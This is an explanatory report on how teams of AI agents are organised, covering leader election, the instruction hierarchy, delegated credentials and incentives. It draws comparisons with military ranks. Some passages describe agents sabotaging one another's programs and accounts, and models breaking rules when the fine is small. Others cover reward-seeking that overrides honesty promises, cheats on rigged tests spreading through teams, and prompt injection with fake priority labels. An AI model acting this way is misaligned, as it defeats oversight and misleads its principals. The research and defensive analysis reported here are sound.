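One lead may have been able to manage 999 helpers because the agents also had a shared database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. The database could take over most of the routine coordination and leave the lead to divide up the problem. A database of this kind can handle changes from 1,000 agents at once, while Cursor's locked file could not handle them from twenty. According to the overload argument, one lead should not be able to manage that many helpers directly. If each helper had asked just one question during the run, the lead would have had to answer one every 103 seconds without a break.

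The improvement can't be credited to the lead, because too much else had changed. The second team had a newer model and far more agents, and it started with a list of 59 intermediate steps and 47 smaller results that the first team had already proved. The lead may mostly have replaced the researcher who had set priorities in the summer, in which case the team got its direction from a member instead of from outside.

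The second team also avoided a more ordinary problem, a shortage of computing resources. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on a single machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Cursor's agents also slowed one another down by using the same disk. A developer who saw only that a bigger team had stalled might blame its organisation when the team just needed more computers.

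### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The largest of these teams has the least clear organisation. In September 2026 OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems each with a million-dollar prize. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when the fluid starts at rest and the force on it is smooth.

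OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes in some detail how the levels above the team worked. OpenAI divided its agents into groups of various sizes, and agents could communicate only within their group. Staff gave groups different versions of the problem, so some tried to prove that infinite speeds were possible and others that they were impossible. After a group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Staff later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new instructions. The group of about 10,000 agents that found the proof had received this kind of help, and it finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

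At this level the project was clearly hierarchical. People at OpenAI decided which groups existed, what each one worked on and when the groups learned of one another's ideas.

OpenAI has not disclosed how the 10,000 agents organised themselves. It has not said whether they had one lead, hundreds or none, who divided up the work, or how agents chose whom to write to. A hierarchy could have formed without anyone planning it. In Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026), 50 agents with no appointed leader had to build a civilisation in Minecraft, and they began asking the agent listed first in their directory for approval. The Navier–Stokes proof is therefore not evidence that 10,000 agents can work together as equals, or that they need a leader.

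The figures OpenAI did release suggest that the agents did not communicate much. They sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. If the group of 10,000 sent all of them over the full 88 hours, each agent sent about 270 on average, or three an hour. The agents wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message, roughly the length of a short novel, so they did most of their work alone.

The load still depends on how many agents read each message. If each message went to only one agent, each agent received about three an hour and could easily keep up. If every message went to the whole group, each agent received about 30,000 an hour, far more than it could read. The group must have had some way of limiting who read what, but any of a leader, a search tool or separate discussion boards could have done that.

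An experiment could show whether a leader helped, but running one at this scale would be expensive. OpenAI executives told reporters that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). A fair comparison would require paying for at least two such teams, one with a leader and one without, to solve a problem that OpenAI has already solved.

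## Do AI agents need anything like rank to know whose instructions count?

Each of OpenAI's 10,000 agents had to decide which messages to act on. Soldiers have the same problem, and rank helps them with it even if nobody is ambitious, lazy or afraid. With ranks, they know who takes charge when strangers have to work together, as in the mixed units in Vietnam in 1979, and who takes over when a commander is killed. Rank also helps them judge whether the person giving an order is entitled to give it.

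Agents can face all of these situations. An orchestrator may crash halfway through a job, a shop's agent may have to deal with a customer's agent, and any agent may receive a message whose sender claims more authority than it has. Software can handle each situation without giving anyone a lasting personal title, although some methods work much better than others.

### Replacing a lost leader

When an orchestrator stops, its workers need exactly one replacement, because the work stalls without one and having two leads to conflicting orders. Computer scientists call this problem leader election, and they had good solutions for ordinary computers long before anyone built teams of language models.

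One of these is Raft, which Ongaro and Ousterhout introduced in *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (2014). Raft keeps identical copies of a record on several computers. One computer, the leader, decides what goes into the record, and the others copy it. The leader also regularly sends the others a short message, called a heartbeat, to show that it is still working.

Suppose there are five computers, A to E, and A, the leader, loses its network connection.

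1. **Timeout.** The heartbeats stop. Each of the other computers waits for a random time, typically between 150 and 300 milliseconds. C happens to have the shortest wait, 170 milliseconds.
2. **Candidacy.** When C's time runs out, it becomes a candidate. Raft divides time into numbered terms, each with at most one leader. A led in term 4, so C starts term 5, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes.
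3. **Majority vote.** Each computer has one vote per term and gives it to the first candidate that asks, provided the candidate's copy of the record is at least as up to date as its own. B, D and E vote for C, which now has four votes. Three would have been enough.
4. **New term.** C sends out heartbeats, and the others follow it. When A reconnects, it still behaves as the leader of term 4. The others reject its messages because the term is out of date, and A becomes a follower as soon as it learns of term 5.

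Two computers cannot both win the same term, because they would need six votes between them and there are only five. If B and C become candidates at almost the same moment, they may get two votes each, and then neither wins. Both wait for a new random time, and whichever finishes first tries again in term 6. If three of the five computers fail, the remaining two cannot elect a leader, and the system stops until another one recovers.

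Ongaro and Ousterhout originally planned to give each computer its own rank, and a candidate would have withdrawn if it met a higher-ranked one. But if the higher-ranked computer then failed, a lower-ranked one had to stand again, and if it stood too soon, it could undo the election's progress. They adjusted the rules several times, found new problems each time, and replaced the ranks with random waits.

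Ranks can also work in software. In an older method, every computer has a permanent number, and the one with the highest number among those still running takes over. This works if the computers can reliably tell which of them have failed. Raft shows only that dependable succession doesn't need ranks. C won because its wait was the shortest and its record was up to date, and it might lose the next election.

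A developer can use Raft to replace an orchestrator without the agents holding an election. The shared record can include the current orchestrator's name. If that agent stops responding, ordinary software picks another by a rule the developer chose and writes the new name in the record, where every worker can look it up. According to Ongaro and Ousterhout, large computer systems with a single leader typically keep a separate group of computers for this purpose.

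*S-Bus* (2026) describes a system of this general kind, which uses Raft to protect information shared by a team of agents. When the leading computer changes, an update can be lost during a gap of about 5 milliseconds. An agent took about 131 seconds to finish one step of its work, and the software could replace its leader hundreds of times in that period.

### When agents hold the election themselves

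Language models are much less reliable when they have to choose a leader by talking. In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) put agents in networks where each could message only its neighbours. They allowed enough rounds for information to cross the whole network. They then asked every agent whether it was the leader, and the team passed only if exactly one answered yes.

In networks of 4 to 16 agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed every time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 96 per cent of the time, and Claude 3.5 Haiku passed 19 per cent of the time. Grötschla and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash in larger networks. At 100 agents, its success rate was close to zero on all five benchmark tasks, including leader election.

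Part of this decline comes from the strict scoring. If each agent independently gives the right answer 99 per cent of the time, a team of 4 passes 96 per cent of the time, a team of 16 passes 85 per cent and a team of 100 passes only 37 per cent. The scoring is still reasonable, since one extra leader is enough to cause conflicting orders. The models are also old, and current ones would probably do better. But in the transcripts, agents often agreed on a method too late to use it, or each followed its own method without telling the others, and better reasoning might not fix this.

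In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) used the same tasks to test whether the shape of the network matters. They kept the model the same and ran networks of 4, 8, 16, 50 and 100 agents. The table compares leader election with consensus, a simpler task in which all the agents must choose the same number, 0 or 1.

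| Network | Leader election | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Small-world (mostly local links, with a few shortcuts) | Failed at every size | Unreliable |
| Scale-free (a few agents have many links) | Failed at every size | Unreliable |
| Delaunay (links between nearby points on a map) | Worked only at medium and large sizes | Unreliable |
| Hierarchical | Worked only at very small sizes | Unreliable |
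| Fully connected | Worked only at very small sizes | Worked consistently |

A fully connected team of 100 reached consensus in three rounds, using about 2.6 million tokens. The small-world team of 100 used 10.7 million and did not reach consensus. Yet full connection did not help large teams elect a leader. This is probably because agents can reach consensus by copying the most common answer, whereas an election requires one agent to answer differently from all the rest. Agents that run the same model and read the same messages tend to draw the same conclusion, so they may all claim the role or all decline it. Raft's random waits solve this problem by making one computer act first.

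Orogat and colleagues recommend full or nearly full connection for tasks such as leader election, but their results support that advice only for consensus. They also ran each configuration only once, so luck may partly explain the odd result that Delaunay networks could elect a leader at larger sizes but not at smaller ones.

Consensus is not always easy either, even when every agent can talk to every other. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked agents to settle on any one of the numbers they had started with. The agents had no stake in which number was chosen, and none was trying to disrupt the others, but only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs succeeded. The success rate fell from 46.6 per cent for teams of 4 to 33.3 per cent for teams of 16. Most of the failed teams ran out of time rather than settling on a wrong number.

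The size of the model made a bigger difference, with Qwen3-14B succeeding 67.4 per cent of the time and the smaller Qwen3-8B 15.8 per cent. Warning the agents that there might be saboteurs also made a bigger difference, lowering Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent.

A fixed rule would have made most of these elections unnecessary. Every agent in the AgentsNet tasks had a unique name, and in a fully connected network every agent knew all the names. If the instructions had made the agent whose name came first alphabetically the leader, those teams could have had a leader before sending any messages. The 50 agents in Minecraft that began asking the first agent in their directory for approval had adopted a similar rule on their own.

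Rank gives officers an agreed order of authority. It is useful partly because everybody knows the order before they meet, whether or not the senior officer is the better one. Agents also benefit from an agreed order, but theirs can be arbitrary, such as alphabetical order, and can last for just one job.

### Badges among strangers

Agents that meet for the first time may run on models from different companies. Telling them which models the others use can make it harder for them to choose a leader.

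In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues ran elections among 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families. In each round, every agent voted for a leader and sent a message to two others. A candidate needed three quarters of the votes to win. When the agents could see one another's model family, they took 40 per cent more rounds and generated 80 per cent more tokens. They formed factions with agents that shared their label, although the task did not reward this.

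The labels themselves caused the split. Factions still formed when Del Giudice and colleagues shuffled the labels to make them false or replaced the names with colours, but the factions disappeared when the researchers removed the labels.

Like regimental badges, these labels divided the agents into groups but did not show which group should lead. A label that ranked all the agents might have shortened the elections, as the alphabetical rule would, but no agent in this experiment had one.

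Agents can also gain influence without rank. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports on groups with 12 agents from a larger model and 12 from a smaller model in the same family, which had to settle on a common label. The larger model's agents had no authority over the others, but their choice won 81 per cent of the time with Claude 5 and 67 per cent with GPT-5.

It is unclear whether a team should rely on leaders who emerge like this. In *Silo-Bench* (2026), an agent counted as an emergent leader if it received more than one and a half times the average number of messages. Teams with such an agent did not do consistently better than teams without one. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), simulated groups faced a dilemma in which everybody gains most if all cooperate, and groups with elected leaders had 55.4 per cent higher welfare than leaderless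 groups. An elected leader has a recognised job, whereas an agent that receives many messages may just be busy, but the tasks differ too much to compare the two results directly.

### Telling an order from other text

Workers in a team with a leader still have to distinguish the leader's orders from everything else they read. This is harder for a language model than for a soldier, because instructions, web pages and emails all reach the model as text. Developers therefore train models to give some sources priority over others, an arrangement called the instruction hierarchy. Wallace and colleagues formalised it in 2024, and *IH-Benchmark* (2026) describes it as a central idea in making language models secure.

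*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes a common order of priority for the instructions a model receives. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, comes first, followed by the user's messages, the earlier conversation, and the output of tools such as a web search or an email program. The model should follow the higher source when two instructions conflict, and can follow both otherwise.

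Suppose a company's system prompt forbids an agent from sharing project details outside the company. The user asks the agent to deal with an email that contains a request for these details. The agent should treat the request as part of the email's contents and not send the details. If it sends them, it has fallen for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model was only supposed to read.

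Some researchers want more levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five: the platform's rules, the developer's instructions, each user's settings, the user's messages, and data from tools. A model then has to learn ten priorities, one for each pair of levels. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that any small, fixed set of levels is a bottleneck, because agents receive instructions from many sources.

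In all these versions, a message's authority comes from the channel it arrives through. Attackers try to add authority by writing in the message that it is important, but this should have no effect. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a set of training examples, includes a demand for a secret PIN labelled as a system instruction with a priority of 1,000, followed by an instruction labelled priority 1,001. In the story of the narrow road in Vietnam, soldiers ignored a real division commander because he had no badge. A badly trained model makes the opposite mistake of obeying anyone who claims authority.

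Models do make this mistake, because training teaches them to follow the hierarchy but doesn't guarantee that they will. Researchers are still looking for better ways to teach it. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes training that rewards a model for working out which instruction takes precedence before it answers. Claude 4 Sonnet rewrote half of the users' requests to conflict with the system prompt. The model being trained had to reject the conflicting part of each of these requests and still help with the rest.

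Tests of how reliably models follow the hierarchy measure different parts of it, so it is hard to give one figure. *IH-Benchmark* lists tests of whether models obey real-world system prompts, can handle many explicit levels, and respond differently depending on the language of an instruction. One test covers system prompts, users, conversation history and tools, but it supplies the tool calls and their results in advance, so the model never uses a tool itself. Good results on such a test may not carry over to an agent that works for hours and chooses its own tools.

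None of the tests in that list is specifically about instructions from another agent, and the usual order has no separate place for them. If an orchestrator's assignment reaches a worker as a user message, the worker should carry it out unless the system prompt forbids it, but if the same assignment arrives as the output of a tool, the worker should treat it as information. A developer may choose between these formats without realising that the choice determines whether the orchestrator has authority over the worker.

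The choice also lets instructions bypass the hierarchy. If an orchestrator reads a web page with a hidden instruction and copies it into a worker's assignment, an instruction that was at the lowest level on the web page reaches the worker with the orchestrator's full authority. The worker cannot tell where it came from.

Some evidence suggests that agents trust one another too easily. Grötschla and colleagues found that agents generally accepted what their neighbours told them, even when it was wrong. In one run, four agents had exchanged enough messages to know that they were all connected. In the last round, one of them, called Jeremy, announced that the others were connected only through him and that he should be the sole coordinator. Two of the other three changed their answers, and the team failed. An orchestrator with a false belief might do even more damage, because it would have authority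 that Jeremy lacked.

*The Civilization Framework* (2026) suggests that the order of messages matters too. An agent treats its assignment as authoritative, and whatever it reads first may influence how it interprets what it reads later, so an early mistake could outweigh a later correction. A developer could easily test this hypothesis by giving agents the same messages in different orders.

### Permission for one task

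A safer approach is to put the final check in other software, so that it doesn't depend on what the model believes. If a worker decides to delete a database but lacks permission, the database software will block the deletion.

This is particularly useful when agents belong to different owners. At present, an agent often logs in as its user, so a website cannot tell the two apart. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends that the agent send an access token with each request, a piece of data that names both the user and the agent. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) likewise argues that an agent needs its own identity and should act only on permissions that a person or another agent has delegated to it.

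Suppose Alice sends an agent to buy the $100 item with a discount code. In a system like the one in *Binding Agent ID* (2025), she first proves her identity with a biometric check. Her software then signs a credential that names her, the agent and the task, and states that the agent may spend up to $120 at this shop before six o'clock.

The shop's software checks the signature, the time and the limit, and accepts the payment of $108. If the credential is valid for only one purchase, the shop marks it as used, and the agent cannot buy a second item with it, whatever its reasons. The shop doesn't need to know how capable or senior the agent is.

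Companies are already developing systems of this kind. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Visa protocol that lets merchants verify agents, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs an authorisation tied to the contents of a particular transaction. The paper also proposes its own system, which checks agents against the same register of authority that a company uses for its human staff.

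An agent can pass on part of its permission. Alice's agent might allow a helper to spend $15 on delivery, but it could not allow the helper to spend $500. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes tokens whose permissions can only become narrower as agents pass them on. It also describes a way to withdraw permission from one link in the chain. If an agent has permission from both Alice and Bob and Alice withdraws hers, the agent keeps its access through Bob.

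*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a formal result that a single agent whose identity nobody can verify undermines the checks on every agent after it in the chain. A valid signature also doesn't show that an action is wise. If somebody tricks Alice's agent into buying the wrong item for $108, every check will still pass.

The Red Army used a paper version of this method in 1918, when an order from a military council was valid only with a commissar's signature. But troops had to obey a signed order, whereas Alice's credential only allows her agent to buy something, and the shop can refuse to sell. Agents with different owners cannot give each other orders unless somebody above them both has arranged it. Otherwise they have to negotiate, or one can accept a contract from the other for a single task.

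### Closer to a job title than a rank

A developer can combine these methods to build a team with very strict command. The shared record names one orchestrator, the workers accept assignments only from that agent, and other software blocks any action outside the workers' permissions. The orchestrator's authority ends when the job ends.

This resembles the Soviet job titles before 1935 more than the ranks that replaced them. Strangers could learn little from those titles, but software can look up in a fraction of a second who holds a post, so a team of agents of any size can use temporary titles.

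Agents still need something like an officer's service record, because an orchestrator has to know which workers are good at mathematics and which have failed at similar tasks. *The Civilization Framework* goes further and argues that agents with broader memories should guide those with narrower ones. That would be a kind of seniority, but less stable than an officer's, because a developer can copy one agent's memory to another in moments.

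Del Giudice and colleagues recommend giving the orchestrator the name of the company behind each agent's model, while showing the other agents only the abilities relevant to the task. An agent's record would then help it get a job without giving it authority over other agents once the job was done.

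## Does it matter that AI agents have no pay, careers or fear?

An army uses officers' service records to choose whom to promote, and the hope of promotion motivates officers to build good records. Software can store an agent's record equally well, but the agent has no salary to raise and no career to advance. If the Soviet and Chinese governments restored ranks mainly to influence what officers wanted and feared, their decisions are a poor guide to organising agents.

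### What ranks did for officers

Ranks gave officers at least five kinds of motive, most of which are easy to find in the documents on the reforms of 1935 and 1988:

- Reward. According to the Soviet resolution of 1935, a rank had to reflect an officer's achievements, and better pay and housing came with the new titles. Under the Chinese regulations of 1988, as amended in 1994, the army can promote officers early for outstanding service in battle or at work.
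- Retention. The Chinese regulations lay out a long career. In peacetime, a college graduate who earns every promotion on schedule rises from second lieutenant to senior colonel in 22 years, and keeps the rank after retiring.
- Status. The regulations define a rank as, among other things, "an honour granted to him by the State". In a passage that Workers Hammer reprints, Trotsky called the aim of the Soviet reform "a new social weight" for officers.
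- Obedience in danger. On May Day, young Red Army soldiers swore to spare neither their strength nor their lives, as Trotsky recalled in 1936. An army that asks for this needs something to offer and something to threaten. A Chinese officer who breaks discipline can lose a rank, and the wait for the next promotion then starts again. The Chinese package of 1988 also included payments to the families of soldiers killed in action, according to the Los Angeles Times.
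- Loyalty to the government. A Chinese officer's first rank depends partly on "political integrity". Trotsky traced the Soviet officers' privileges to "the political needs of the ruling stratum", a phrase that *Changes in the Red Army*, a chapter on a Marxist website, quotes with approval.

The stated aims of the Chinese regulations also include "facilitating the command and management of the Army". But 16 of the 35 articles deal with how officers gain, improve or lose their ranks. Only one covers which of two officers is the superior, and it places the one with the higher post above the one with the higher rank. The chairman of the Central Military Commission, who commands all of China's armed forces, has no rank.

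Obedience is the motive with the least support in the Soviet documents of 1935. *Commissars Converted into Political Deputies* (1940), a decree of the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet, is much clearer about obedience. The decree turned the commissars into political deputies to bring about a "further increase of the authority of the commander".

AI agents have no direct counterpart to these motives. An agent cannot leave for a better-paid job, a developer who likes its work can start a hundred copies of it, and nobody has to persuade it to risk its life. Anthropic's researchers write that agents have "no reputation to lose", no courts to settle their disputes and no colleagues who know their past. They count this as a weakness because people use reputations and courts to keep one another honest.

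A developer therefore has no reason to copy most of what ranks did for officers. But agents do have some incentives, and they don't always do as they are told.

### Conflict without ambition

Cursor's equal agents had no careers to protect, yet they avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Agents can also fight, as they did when Anthropic gave three agents running the same model contradictory jobs. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first about the other two. They soon treated one another as saboteurs. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down the others' programs, and disguised their own programs as somebody else's.

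With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled.

The agents fought because each had a goal and something in its way, though none stood to gain anything by winning. Voroshilov and Stalin may have had personal reasons for defying the commander above them at Tsaritsyn, but agents can undermine one another without any. A superior who compared the three assignments would have noticed the contradiction before the fight began, which is a fair argument for having a superior. But the superior has to check the orders, because the contradictory ones came from above.

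Agents also respond to penalties that somebody else would pay. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked twelve models to recommend a supplier of printer toner. A new environmental rule required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so obeying the rule cost the company $2,400 more.

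When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash always chose a certified supplier. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it did so only 34 per cent of the time. With a likely audit and a fine of $7,200, it always did so again. The model seems to have treated the small fine as the price of breaking the rule. If the chance of an audit is one in ten, for example, breaking the rule costs $240 on average and saves $2,400. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to an experiment at day-care centres, where more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine.

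The company would have paid the fine, so the agent was weighing the cost to its employer rather than fearing for itself. Telling Grok 4.1 Fast in its instructions that another company had been fined also raised how often it obeyed from 8 per cent to 92 per cent. Each of these figures rests on at most 25 attempts, but the changes are far too large to be chance. A developer can therefore influence agents with penalties, though a small penalty may do more harm than none.

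### The score as a kind of wage

The score a model receives in training is the closest thing it has to a wage. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This works whether or not the model wants a high score. But the model may learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that, even when its developers wanted something else. Researchers call this reward-seeking.

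It is hard to detect, because a good grader rewards the behaviour the developers want. A model that serves the developers and a model that serves the grader then act in the same way. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them:

1. They generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and papers about a world in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
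2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents in which the two preferences were swapped.
3. They gave both copies coding tasks that forced a choice between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work.

The first copy should keep more promises than the second if the model is guided only by what the leadership wants, and break more if it is guided by the grader.

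Højmark and colleagues ran this test on unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one training run. With an early version, the copy that had learned the grader rewards finishing broke its promise 40 per cent of the time, and the other copy did so 24 per cent of the time. With a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

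The late version already broke its promise nearly 90 per cent of the time before it read any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewards finishing did not make it worse. The opposite belief made it honest, which shows that its honesty depended heavily on what it thought would score well. We don't want that in an honest worker. But none of these versions had received safety training, and the tests were mostly about coding, so the figures don't describe the o3 that people used. On 14 other coding tests, of harmless style choices, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average, but the size of the rise varied widely.

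Unlike an officer working for a promotion, a model at work usually receives no more training scores, and its behaviour is closer to a habit left by past ones. But that habit may extend to new graders, and Højmark and colleagues count a program that monitors a model at work as a grader too. Worker agents might therefore give an orchestrator that checks their results whatever seems likely to pass the check, whether or not it is their best work.

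### A manager who could send work back

The Leiden University experiment with two almost identical teams comes close to testing this. Agachan and colleagues had each team write a business report on each of 43 gaming laptops, 86 reports in all, using product data and customer reviews. Both teams had the same models in the same roles. The Manager of the hierarchical team could order a worker to redo a job, but the worker faced no penalty for ignoring the order.

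The workers nearly always made changes, and the reports came out slightly worse. Five language models rated each report from 1 to 5. The flat teams scored higher on utility, which covers the depth and practical value of the analysis (d = 0.42), and on clarity (d = 0.34). The d value is the average difference between the two reports on the same laptop, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Both leads were only about a tenth of a point. The flat team had the better overall score on 28 laptops, the hierarchical team had the better score on 14, and they tied on one.

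The hierarchical teams also used 51.5 per cent more tokens and took about a third longer. Their reports were no longer than the flat teams', but they contained 53 per cent more hedging words such as "may" and "could", about five per thousand words instead of three.

Agachan and colleagues compared successive drafts and traced the difference to revision. The hierarchical team's first draft was neither longer nor more hedged than the flat team's finished report on the same laptop. In the 31 runs where the Writer wrote a second draft, that draft had about two more hedges per thousand words than the first. The Writer typically kept 88 per cent of the text and added qualifications rather than rethinking the analysis. In the 11 runs where the Manager never used its power, the hierarchical reports scored slightly higher than the flat ones, though with so few runs this could easily be chance.

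Clarity also fell by about 0.14 points with each revision request. This is weaker evidence, because a Manager is more likely to send back work that is already poor, and leaving out the three runs with the most requests halves the drop.

The drafts show that revision made the reports more cautious, but not that authority was the reason. The flat team never revised anything, so the experiment compares revision under orders with no revision at all. If the Critic had asked the Writer, as an equal, for a second draft, the Writer might have hedged just as much. The two Managers also read different amounts. The hierarchical one read everything on the shared board after each step, which ought to have helped its team, while the flat one read only the latest contribution.

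There are other reasons for caution about the result:

- The teams did only one kind of task.
- Language models did the marking, and they may dislike hedging more than people do. Two human judges compared the reports on 20 of the laptops. Together they preferred the flat team's report in 21 of 39 choices, which is close to an even split, and they disagreed with each other about which team was better.
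- Some of the hedging may have been right. A claim about why customers dislike a laptop, based on a handful of reviews, probably deserves a "may".
- The Manager had almost no factual mistakes to catch. On a strict check, 85 of the 86 reports gave every technical specification correctly.

The last of these limits how far the result applies. Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's power to send work back is worth having when the manager can verify something, but becomes a liability when it can only give an opinion. Their experiment supports the second claim but could not test the first, because there was so little to correct.

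### Deference to a label

In other experiments, a few words about status changed how much agents deferred. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents in which the third always recommended a flawed plan. The team rejected the plan in all ten cases when the instructions gave that agent no special standing, but adopted it in all ten when the later agents read that the third was "highly experienced". Ten cases is a small sample.

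A label can also make an agent too stubborn. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1-nano deferred to its partner 76 per cent of the time when the two had equal status, but 37 per cent when it had high status. A senior agent is therefore less likely to listen to a partner that knows something important. More reassuringly, the same experiments found that kinds of status unrelated to competence swayed the models less than they sway people.

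These labels work much like ranks, except that a Soviet colonel's title was supposed to stand for years of assessed service, while a developer can type "highly experienced" without any evidence.

Agents will also break a rule when a manager lets them. In the toner experiment, Okamoto and colleagues added a note in which a manager left the choice of supplier to the staff. The models then stopped obeying the environmental rule altogether in 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine. But they did not defer to every claim of authority. GPT-OSS-120B still obeyed the rule 67 per cent of the time when an employee bluntly said they were overriding it, but only 9 per cent of the time when the employee cited an urgent deadline.

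Trotsky needed commissars, prosecutions and eventually the death penalty to make soldiers follow good orders. A developer is more likely to have agents that give in to a bad order or a baseless criticism. The need to secure obedience was a large part of the case for hierarchy in 1918, but it is a much weaker reason to put an agent in charge of a team, which still needs somebody to make decisions.

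### How cheating spreads among equals

The same readiness to follow others causes trouble in flat teams, where agents take their cues from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to write programs that passed a set of tests, but one test in each set expected a wrong answer, so an honest program always failed it. An agent could report the fault, or it could break its instructions and cheat by writing code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer.

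In the first experiments, which used the model GPT-5.6 Luna, 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid also put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of everybody's submissions. Software labelled each submission "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

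A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no bad example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, although it offered no reward beyond a label.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours and no submission had a label. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. Without warnings from honest agents, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

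Agents probably copy cheats both because an "accepted" label looks like permission and because the cheat shows them how to pass a test that no honest program can pass. They often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning, and labels changed their behaviour a good deal even when the code was identical. But permission cannot explain why most agents still copied a cheat that the software had labelled rejected.

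The habit mostly disappeared when agents lost their memory of it. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on the next problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had begun with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, 39 per cent cheated. A developer can clear every agent's memory between jobs, which no army can do with a regiment that has picked up bad habits.

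The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied a cheat that used an extra file to make failed tests appear as passes. The earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied it in 85 per cent of attempts after seeing ten examples, while GPT-5.5 almost never did. The study's cheating agents had learned it in reinforcement learning, where it earned them high scores.

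An agent that behaves well alone may therefore not behave well in a team. This is a serious argument against leaving a flat team unsupervised. One cheat can be enough to cause the problem, even in a small team that isn't overloaded.

### Would a supervisor stop the spread?

Putting somebody in charge of checking the work may not stop workers from cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read every submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated too.

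The reviewer and the workers ran the same model. It recognised the cheat almost every time as a reviewer but copied it about a third of the time as a worker, so an inability to tell right from wrong does not explain the copying.

The table compares what Vaid tried. The figures come from several experiments with the same model, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
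|---|---|
| A cheat labelled accepted | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat | 76% |
| An unlabelled cheat, and one warning | 15% |
| An unlabelled cheat, and two warnings | 3% |

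Warnings in the team's chat worked best, and a peer with no authority could post them. But they worked well only if nobody had accepted the cheat yet. Once the software had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning. Official approval therefore influenced agents more than a colleague's honest warning did, and a supervisor that approves a cheat by mistake may do more damage than having no supervisor.

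Hu and colleagues found that the leader of a hierarchy can also favour agents that cheat, and can easily spread bad advice to everyone below. When orchestrators assigned tasks on the basis of each agent's past work and test results, several chose the cheating agent more often than an honest version of the same agent, because cheating had given it a better record. When the cheating agent did the planning, honest agents carried out its plans. Llama 3.3 70B cheated on 16 per cent of problems at the first attempt, and on 41 per cent when the planner could see its failures and revise the plan. With an honest planner, hardly any agent cheated.

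Separate agents that checked finished work did better. They blocked most cheats before delivery, and some let almost none through, although even the strictest rejected some honest solutions. Most became more lenient when they could see that the code had passed its tests, so a supervisor should judge the work without seeing the test results.

But other agents can still read a cheat that is blocked before it reaches the customer. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, and leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would stop the spread. If it would, an ordinary program could hide submissions until they passed, without any agent needing authority over another.
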